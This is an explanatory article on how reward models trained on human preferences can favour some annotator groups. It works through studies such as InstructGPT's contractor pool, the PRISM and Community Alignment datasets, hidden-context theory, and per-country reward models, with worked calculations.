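Gender is the best-documented alternative explanation. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants but 22 per cent of the White ones, and men shared more in Round 1. Oliveira and colleagues describe the gender effect both as "about 10% more" and as double the difference between the ethnic groups, so its size is unclear. If men shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women, the gender mix would account for about a quarter of the gap between the groups (0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026). If they shared 0.2 more, it would account for about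 half. The ethnic difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender and politics. However, they divided the training traces by ethnicity without balancing them by gender, so the "Latino" reward function probably also reflects a larger share of men.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The researchers have published their data and code, so anyone could retrain the reward functions on equal numbers of men and women, or check whether people shared soon after the exclamation mark appeared. Researchers could also ask new participants whether they thought the other cook was human, and have them play a round alone, for money, to measure how fast and consistent they are when the goal is known.

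The most useful change would be to vary how much help the bot needs. If both cooks had onions beside their stoves, participants who shared out of concern should mostly stop, while those who shared by mistake, or because it seemed part of the task, would probably keep sharing.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a mathematical reason for varying the partner. In their model, a cook's total reward is

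R = own reward + λ × (average of the other cooks' own rewards)

where λ is the cook's altruism. It is 0 for a selfish cook, 1 for a cook who values others' rewards as much as their own, and negative for a spiteful one. With only one set of partners, different combinations of own reward and λ can produce the same behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every cook with two sufficiently different sets of partners determines λ exactly, and own rewards up to a constant. A cook who simply likes putting onions on the bridge will do so with any partner, while an altruistic cook will adjust to what each partner wants.

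They tested this with three simulated chefs working in pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in estimated altruism was 0.076 when the learner saw one pair and 0.008 when it saw all three. With another method, which learned from a single pair, agents set to be more altruistic did not help their partners and sometimes made them worse off.

Round 1 of the cooking game resembles the single-pair case, since everyone had the same kitchen and the same kind of partner. New partners would help, but an engineer comparing two groups would still need a separate measure of consistency, because the theorem assumes that cooks know what their partners want, treat all partners with equal concern and share the same β.

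In an earlier study, *A cultural decision-making model for negotiation based on inverse reinforcement learning*, Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2012) examined the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $100 and both get nothing if the other refuses. They considered three explanations for differences between the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia: skill, expectations about other players, and goals. To try to rule out the first two, they trained players for each country's version of the game using reward functions from all four countries. A country's own reward function reproduced its behaviour best in six of eight cases and tied in the other two, so they concluded that the countries' goals differ.

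That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The players were simulations built to match published distributions of offers and responses, and a reward function fitted to one country's behaviour has an advantage in reproducing it. In another comparison, the player trained on American offers matched the American data worse than the players trained on offers from the other three countries.

### A group average and its members

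Each agent in the cooking game learned from a group's average behaviour, which hides differences within the group. The test statistic for Round 1 implies that ethnic group alone explained about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing. Knowing a person's group would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting their sharing by only about 2 per cent.

The average may not describe a typical member of either group. Nobody can share less than zero, yet the standard deviations (0.28 for the Latino participants and 0.21 for the White ones) are larger than the averages, so probably many people shared nothing and a few shared a lot. An agent that matches the average by sharing occasionally could be unlike most people in either group.

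The labels are also broad. Oliveira and colleagues count anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there as Latino, which includes many national cultures, and all their participants lived in the United States. An assistant that chose its reward function based on a user's stated ethnicity would be relying on weak evidence.

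## Who labels the answers

The cooking-game researchers knew which group each player belonged to. Chatbot developers usually pool all their annotators' judgments into one reward model, which has no information about who made each judgment. It is therefore important to know who the annotators are and whether some influence the model more than others.

### The first annotators

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. For each of about 33,000 prompts, almost all in English, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. The reward model learned from every pair in each ranking, so nine answers gave it 36 comparisons.

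Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves.

| Nationality | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

These percentages amount to about four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans. More than half the contractors did not reply, and the percentages are shares of the people who did, not of the comparisons they made.

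Other early annotators were more often American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, describes its labellers as "more likely to be White and American". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, relied on about 30 main workers. Half came from Upwork, and half were US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly comparisons. In another Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 324 US-based workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Of these, 79 per cent were White and 66 per cent had at least a college degree, twice the national figure.

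OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for its labelers, while Bai and colleagues let workers use their own common sense to decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

### Opinions closer to those of American graduates

Tests of OpenAI's models suggest that they have not picked up Filipino or Bangladeshi views, despite the labelers' nationalities shown in the table. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American survey questions with those of different groups of Americans, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

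| OpenAI model | No high school diploma | College graduate | Postgraduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base model) | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.784 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.674 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The base model, which had not yet learned from any annotators, was closest to the opinions of the least educated Americans. The three models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions were closest to those of the most educated. Tuning lowered the match with every group, including postgraduates, but lowered it least for the highly educated.

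Because the surveys cover only Americans, they cannot show whether a model is closer to Americans or to Bangladeshis, but international evidence is consistent with their findings. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that tuning on human preferences creates disparities between English dialects and between countries' opinions, although it improves models' abilities in several languages. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models over-represented opinions from Western, developed countries.

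The puzzle may be smaller than it seems, because OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after the InstructGPT paper, and different people may have labelled its data.

### Why nationality may matter so little

Reward models may inherit some of their values from the base model, but the way OpenAI recruited and directed its annotators probably matters too.

Seventeen of the 19 annotators who answered the survey had a degree, seven of them a master's, and about three-quarters were under 35. A young Bangladeshi graduate who does freelance work in English may well have more in common with an American graduate than with most Bangladeshis. This could explain the link with education even if nationality had no effect.

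OpenAI chose annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement with their own judgments. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. People who pass such a test will probably agree with one another more than one would expect from their nationalities.

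One result suggests that the screening made little difference. OpenAI hired a second, unscreened group from the same suppliers, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. Its members also agreed with each other slightly more often, in 77 per cent of cases compared with 73 per cent for the screened group. But this is a weak test of cultural differences, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and people from any country can notice that.

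The annotators' instructions may have mattered more. OpenAI's researchers wrote them and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They tried to avoid an American slant, telling annotators, for example, that "football" should not mean American football. They also told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much, which would mean the model learned a preference that came from OpenAI.

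A contractor who wants more work has a reason to pick the answer the client would like, even without being told to. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' preferences depended partly on who was paying them. The standard human model, in which choices express the chooser's own preferences, may therefore describe paid annotators badly wherever they live.

Finally, most of the prompts gave annotators little opportunity to express opinions on subjects such as immigration. About 46 per cent asked for a piece of writing, such as a story about a frog, and another 11 per cent asked for ideas.

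Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions affect the data. A researcher could separate some of these explanations by giving annotators in several countries the same instructions, then varying the instructions within each country.

### The origins of "delve"

Annotators' backgrounds might show more clearly in a chatbot's vocabulary than in its opinions. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In 2024 a column in *The Guardian* linked this to outsourced work in Africa, where annotators may have preferred answers containing words common in their own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English.

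*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that have spread rapidly in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no evidence that they were especially common in any variety of English. This is weak evidence against the theory that ChatGPT picked up the words from its labelers' variety of English. Most of the samples have only about a million words, so a word used twice per million words would appear about twice in each, and even a large difference between countries could go unnoticed.

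Better evidence supports tuning as the cause, whatever the annotators' dialect. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable scientific abstracts were to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. Abstracts by ChatGPT were slightly less predictable than abstracts by people to the base version, but considerably more predictable to the tuned version. Their 2025 paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.2 and found that the adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51 times per million in the tuned version's.

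For the 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward also recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts with similar content, one of which contained more of the words the tuned model favours. After excluding inattentive participants, the researchers had 4,039 choices, 52.4 per cent of which were for the abstract with more of these words.

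Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats each choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but tested whether the rate differed from zero rather than from 50 per cent, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 49 to 55.5 per cent, so an even split is still plausible.

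If the preference is real, it corresponds to a reward gap of only ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. Training could still amplify it, since developers adjust a chatbot to produce whatever scores highest. But the experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it cannot show that dialect is the cause. Juzek and Ward regard the dialect explanation as unproven, pointing out that annotators also tend to be young and that people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

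### PRISM

Researchers can study such questions more easily if they know who made each judgment. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds alongside their ratings of 21 language models. They included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States and recruited separately in 33 other countries. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

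Participants first described themselves and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Participants had 8,011 conversations and rated 68,371 answers.

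The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa.

Some of this movement is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the ten leading models each came first about equally often. The models are so closely matched that a small difference in ratings can move one of them several places.

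How well a model did also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, and claude-2 did the reverse. This complicates comparisons between groups, because people from different backgrounds raised different subjects. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. Kirk and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the relationships they tested between identity and choice of subject were significant, when chance alone would produce about 1 per cent.

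Individuals also often preferred different answers to the same question, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. Features such as length, formatting and refusals to answer explained only 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. Kirk and colleagues encourage others to separate the effects of the participant, the model and the conversation. Until someone does, it is unclear how much a person's group explains beyond their individual tastes and the topic.

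The InstructGPT data give a rough idea of how much the choice of annotators affects a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the held-out group. The gap is small, but all the annotators worked under the same instructions.

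### Choosing a model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for a whole country. They drew samples of participants, found the model each sample rated highest, and measured how much everyone else liked it. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the wider population disliked. When only men chose, other people were generally worse off.

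In the American data, models chosen by samples of 100 White participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than models chosen by representative samples of the same size, but they suited non-White participants less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-White samples.

No model satisfied most people. In the American sample, participants preferred the most popular model in 45 per cent of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others.

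### How people use a slider

People can use the same scale in different ways. Suppose two participants have equally strong but opposite preferences. The first uses most of the scale and gives answer A 85 and answer B 45. The second stays near the middle and gives A 58 and B 62. A wins easily, with an average of 71.5 to B's 53.5, because the first participant uses more of the scale.

Converting the ratings to rankings solves this problem, because each participant then contributes one vote. But analysts often treat small differences as ties. Kirk and colleagues used a five-point threshold when ranking the models, which would discard the second participant's preference.

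They acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. They chose the slider because it records how strongly people feel and because ratings can be converted to rankings later, but not the reverse. They also hid the numbers from participants so that one score would not influence the next. One person may still reserve "Perfect" for rare cases while another uses it freely.

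If rating habits vary between countries, averaging raw ratings will give some countries more influence than others, and it would be unwise to guess which. The students in Mumbai spread their ratings of pens slightly more widely than the Californians did, while the participants in Seoul gave very similar average ratings to six different wrongs. A developer could calibrate each person's scale by having everyone rate the same few answers, but this assumes that people feel about equally strongly about those answers.

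### Why consistency gives a group more influence

Asking people only which answer they prefer avoids differences in how they use a scale, but not differences in how consistently they choose. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of comparisons between answers A and B. The first group prefers A by one unit and has a consistency parameter, β, of 2. The second prefers B by one unit and has a β of 1. Under the noisy-rational formula, the shares choosing A are

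first group: exp(2) / [exp(2) + 1] = 0.881

second group: 1 / [1 + exp(1)] = 0.269

Overall, A wins 57.5 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that sets β to 1 for everyone converts this into a gap of ln(0.575/0.425), or 0.30, in favour of A. The groups are the same size and their preferences are equally strong, so the correct average gap is zero. The model scores A higher only because the first group, which prefers A, chooses more consistently.

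In the next table, the first group's β stays at 2 and the second's varies. The last column shows how large the second group would have to be for an even split.

| β of the second group | Comparisons won by A | Learned gap in favour of A | Share of annotators the second group needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 0.30 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 0.53 | 76% |

With a β of 1, the second group could make up 60 per cent of the annotators and its preferred answer could still score lower, however many comparisons the developer collected. Training a chatbot on these scores could make the outcome more one-sided, because a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer would give A every time.

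The earlier pen experiment suggests how large the effect might be. If annotators had the β values calculated from it (3.04 in California and 1.88 in Mumbai), and the two groups had equally strong but opposite preferences, the Californians' favourite would win 54 per cent of comparisons. This is only an illustration, since choosing a pen to keep is different from judging a chatbot's answer for pay.

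These comparisons, like the choices of the drivers in two towns, have another possible explanation. The second group may be just as consistent as the first but care half as much. The reward model would then favor the preferences of the people who care more, which many would consider fair.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity and random error as examples of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input.

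They prove that when context is hidden, standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each option's count is its average chance of beating the other options. In the example above, A has the higher count because it wins 57.5 per cent of the time.

The Borda count can differ sharply from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators have high incomes and lose one unit from reading about it, while the other 20 per cent gain ten. The average benefit is

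0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

so the chatbot should mention the grant. But if everyone chooses what suits them, the answer with the grant loses 80 per cent of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. The reward model then correctly ranks the options by their average value. Cultural differences are unlikely to meet this condition, because they tend to affect some subjects much more than others. The researchers prove that, in general, no method can reliably recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are.

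Their partial remedy is to train a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model learned from both sets of judgments together, the method detected that information was missing, because the answers explained only 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone.

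A wide range of scores could mean that two cultures disagree or that some annotators are careless. To tell which, a developer would need to know who made each judgment, have several annotators judge each comparison, and include some questions with known answers to measure consistency. OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, to save money.

### A reward model for each country

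Developers could instead train separate reward models. In work presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Oh and colleagues built one for each of seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They left out Britain and the United States, which they treated as representing majority opinion.

Their method, SCPO, starts with a general reward model and adapts it in two steps:

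1. It discards most comparisons in which the country's participants agreed with the general model, since these teach it little about the country.
2. It gives less weight to a comparison the more strongly the general model disagreed with the participant. At the standard setting, if the general model scored the rejected answer one point higher, the comparison counts for 37 per cent of the normal amount (e⁻¹). If the difference was three points, it counts for 5 per cent.

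The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the choices of other participants from the same country, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Reward model | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on all of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best SCPO version | 63.4% | 63.0% |

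With OpenAssistant, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the country's data, and SCPO added 1.3 percentage points. With the larger Tülu 3 model, neither approach made much difference. The test groups were also small, since Oh and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of each country's participants for testing, or three people in a country with 20.

Some of the improvement may not be cultural. Training on Chilean conversations also teaches a model about PRISM's short answers and controversial subjects, which are the same in every country. Testing the Chilean model on Mexican participants would help show how much of what it learned is specific to Chile.

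The second step also relies on a questionable human model. Oh and colleagues reason that when an annotator strongly contradicts the general model, the choice is more likely to be an error. That is plausible if real cultural differences are mild. But if some are large, the method treats differences in what people want as likely errors, and so gives less weight to the comparisons that matter most.

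The results suggest that the adapted models stay close to the general one. On comparisons where participants had disagreed with the general OpenAssistant model, the best SCPO version predicted their choice only 29 per cent of the time. A version that kept only the disagreements, without reducing their weight, predicted 63 per cent of these choices but did worse than guessing overall, at 47 per cent. Oh and colleagues see the low figure as a sign of balance, because a model that scored highly on the disagreements might be adopting extreme or biased views. They add that disagreement with a general model is a convenient measure and does not capture a country's authentic values.

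The average match between the reward models' scores and national survey answers in four countries rose from 83 to 90 per cent, a much larger improvement. But this test covered only countries where SCPO had already done well, and in one of them, Australia, the match fell slightly. All the training conversations were in English, so the Chilean and Mexican models may not represent people who would normally use Spanish.

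### A slight preference for one's own culture

Country-specific training may help so little because culture only slightly affects which answer people prefer. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in 14 countries, each with a different main language, to read summaries of novels and write the moral of each story. Other readers then made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals.

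Readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own region and language. They cared far more about whether the moral fitted the story, and they preferred morals by OpenAI's GPT-4o to those by people from any background. The written morals also differed little between cultures. Two morals for the same story scored 0.42 on a computer measure of similarity if their writers used different languages, and only 0.011 higher if they used the same one (p = 0.054).

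The study had only three writers for each story in each language, so it could have missed larger differences on particular subjects. It also recruited everyone through Prolific, an online research platform that Kirk and colleagues and Juzek and Ward also used. Like OpenAI's contractors, people from different countries who sign up for such work may resemble one another more than their compatriots do, so a slight own-culture preference among them could understate the difference between the populations.

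### What companies disclose

Outsiders usually cannot check whether commercial reward models favour some annotators over others. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2025 that all the major technology companies obscure the details of how they collect human feedback, and that many of the datasets are private. They suspect that companies are partly trying to avoid scrutiny of poor working conditions.

Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting users whose conversations are in the data. To address this, Bai and colleagues recommended in 2022 that developers keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They also suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a public dataset, with a wider range of people deciding what goes into it.

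PRISM provides more information about its raters than most datasets, because it links each rating to an anonymous participant and their background. To correct for differences in consistency, a developer would also need to know how reliably each participant judges, which their age, religion and birthplace do not reveal.

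## What people in five countries prefer, and what models offer them

A developer who knows exactly who the annotators are and how reliably each one judges can still miss what they want if the candidate responses, the answers they choose from, are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares this to asking someone who would like a mamey to choose between an apple and a banana. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people, compared their choices with the output of 21 language models, and then built a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

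### Two dimensions of values

To describe how answers differ, the researchers used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Inglehart and Welzel applied factor analysis, a method for finding answers that tend to go together, to questions such as how important God is in people's lives, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud people are of their country.

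The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values favour reason, individual autonomy and social change. The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values stress the environment, equality for women and gay people, openness to foreigners and a say in decisions.

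Even answers to a request for productivity tips can differ along the first dimension. In the survey, the secular-rational answer explained psychological effects, such as how unfinished tasks stay on people's minds, while the traditional answer praised discipline and the wisdom of earlier generations.

### Sixty everyday requests

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 prompts about ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as planning a wedding toast or overcoming stage fright. Seventy per cent of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

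Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose one of four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had received no instruction about values. The same model drafted the other three answers, and the researchers selected and labelled them. Participants read professional translations in their own languages, except in India, where half read English and half read Hindi.

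A secular-rational or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0. People's average scores clustered around the middle, but in every country many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. The distributions looked similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts were not political. An engineer who adjusted a chatbot to each country's position in the World Values Survey would be relying on differences that did not appear here.

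Some answers differed in more than the values they expressed. When the prompt asked for keyboard shortcuts, the survival answer listed three, while the self-expression answer only asked what kind of workflow the user wanted. When the prompt asked how early to get up, the survival answer gave a time, the self-expression answer asked about the user's ideal morning, and the balanced answer scheduled 110 minutes of activities in 90 minutes. People who simply wanted a useful reply had reason to choose the survival answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the answers on grounds other than values.

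### The answer left out of the scores

The main scores exclude every choice of the default Llama answer, although people chose it often. It usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so counting it would have given that side two of the four options. The last column of the table applies the noisy-rational formula with β = 1 and assumes that people liked the three non-default answers equally.

| Country | Chose the default answer | Inferred reward gap in its favour |
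|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 1.5 |
| Italy | 53% | 1.2 |
| France | 51% | 1.1 |
| Brazil | 45% | 0.9 |
| India | 35% | 0.5 |

Participants in every country chose the default answer more often than the 25 per cent expected from random choice, and those in the United States chose it most often. The Indian participants may have liked it less or chosen less consistently, and translation may also have made it less appealing.

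Excluding the default answers also leaves few choices per person. The average participant saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions. After the exclusion, an American had five or six choices left, or about three per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone with no preference, picking at random from the three curated answers, would have a 37 per cent chance of landing on the traditional side of the middle.

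Some of the apparent disagreement within countries could therefore be noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that preference annotations often reflect no genuine preference, and that the consistency of a person's attitude can help identify the ones that do. Here, researchers could check whether people's scores on half the prompts predict their scores on the other half. Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is real. When Zhang and colleagues put the default choices back, which gives more data per person, scores moved towards self-expression, but a sizeable share of people in every country still leaned towards survival.

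### Twenty-one models in one corner

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and collected 20 answers to each prompt from each model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced one that participants had seen. In English, almost every model's answers were, on average, both secular-rational and self-expressive.

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers align with only 41 per cent of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This rule is lenient in one way, because it counts people far more secular than any model as matches.

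The 41 per cent figure is also close to what chance could produce. If the lowest model scores were exactly in the middle and everyone chose at random three times per dimension, about 63 per cent of people would reach the middle on each dimension and about 40 per cent on both. So the figure should not be read as the share of people whom chatbots satisfy, especially since 61 per cent of American choices went to a chatbot's default answer.

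People also look more varied than models partly because each model's score is averaged over dozens of prompts and each person's over only a handful. This does not explain why the models all lean the same way. Errors by GPT-4o, the judge, might explain a little of that shared lean. It agreed with the researchers' labels in 80 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the language and dimension, but those cases were answers of two or three sentences, and the models could write much more.

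In French, Italian and Portuguese the models leaned the same way, but less uniformly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but stressed free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. Two people in the same Indian city could get answers with different values from one model if one typed in English and the other in Hindi. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

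### Preferences that no choice can reveal

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, religious annotators will pick the kinder or clearer one, and the data won't record that they wanted a religious one.

The formula makes the problem exact. Let an answer's reward be w·t + v·q, where t is how traditional the answer is, q is how clear it is, and w and v are the weights that an annotator gives to each. With β at 1,

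P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w(t_A − t_B) + v(q_A − q_B)]))

When A and B are equally traditional, t_A − t_B is zero and w drops out. Every value of w then fits the choices equally well, however many annotators the developer hires and wherever they live. This happens even if the human model is correct. The reward model may keep whatever leaning it inherited from its base model.

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, relying on randomness in the model's word choice to make them differ. Among sets of four answers generated this way by the 21 models, only 15 per cent contained at least one traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained at least one survival answer. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, each would have about a 4 per cent chance (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15), and a developer would need 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional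 one. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Average coverage rose from 15 to 60 per cent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 per cent for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

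GPT-4o's four independent answers to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When the model wrote four answers together, one suggested talking through the task, another recommended starting with five minutes of work, and a third said that life was not all about productivity.

What counts as diverse still depends on the model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a diverse response can still include viewpoints that the relevant population does not hold. When a language model generates a traditional answer, the result may be a caricature, like the productivity advice about "timeless principles". If traditional people reject the caricature, a learner will wrongly infer that they prefer secular answers.

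### Four ways to train on the answers

To test whether better candidates lead to better learning, the researchers paired prompts from PRISM with three sets of answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o played an annotator who always wanted one particular value. When it judged answers tied, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, so four similar answers gave the learner no information about that value.

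They then tried four methods. Prompting gave the model ten preferred answers as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded new answers that the judge favoured. DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model.

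The table shows how often the judge found the larger Llama model's answers more traditional after training than before. Fifty per cent means no change.

| Method | Independent answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |

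The preference-learning system learned more from the answers of one model asked for variety than from answers sampled independently from 21 models. Developers probably won't get the diversity they want by using many companies' models.

The gains held in every case but one, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as universal. When the smaller Llama model was prompted towards survival values, the negatively correlated answers gave 43 per cent and the original PRISM answers 49 per cent. Independent answers were sometimes useful too. With DPO, they moved the smaller model towards self-expression in 68 per cent of comparisons.

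The same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results. The researchers defend this by saying the experiment tests whether a learner can recover the judge's preference, even if the judge misunderstands traditional values. That is reasonable, but real annotators also care about accuracy, length and tone, so differences in values between candidate answers would probably have a smaller effect on a model trained on people's choices.

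### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues published a first version of the study in July 2025, then collected a second wave of data to correct imbalances among the annotators. The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation. All four came from negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn, when one was a default answer.

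At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same answers. Annotators also explained 44 per cent of their choices. During training, they took attention tests in which only one answer was relevant, for example, a school essay alongside a recipe and a joke. The researchers used these tests to remove careless annotators, but similar questions could also measure consistency.

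The instructions told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." This should reduce the temptation to please the client, which was a problem with OpenAI's early contractors. But it also has everyone choose in the way Savani and colleagues consider typical of middle-class North America. An Indian annotator who follows the instruction may reveal a personal liking that would not guide their choice in front of relatives.

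The annotators are less representative than the survey participants. In India, 69 per cent of annotators were men, 74 per cent were under 35 and about 82 per cent had completed post-secondary education. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, and many people over 55 needed help by video call. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match the target populations on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance the subset on education.

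### Later uses and criticism

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues developed a method that separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. With the Community Alignment dataset, they predicted people's choices better by giving each annotator separate weights on subjective features of the answers. *MixDPO* (2026), which uses the English part of Community Alignment, criticises earlier methods for generally assuming that people express every preference with the same strength or reliability, even though those methods allow people to prefer different things.

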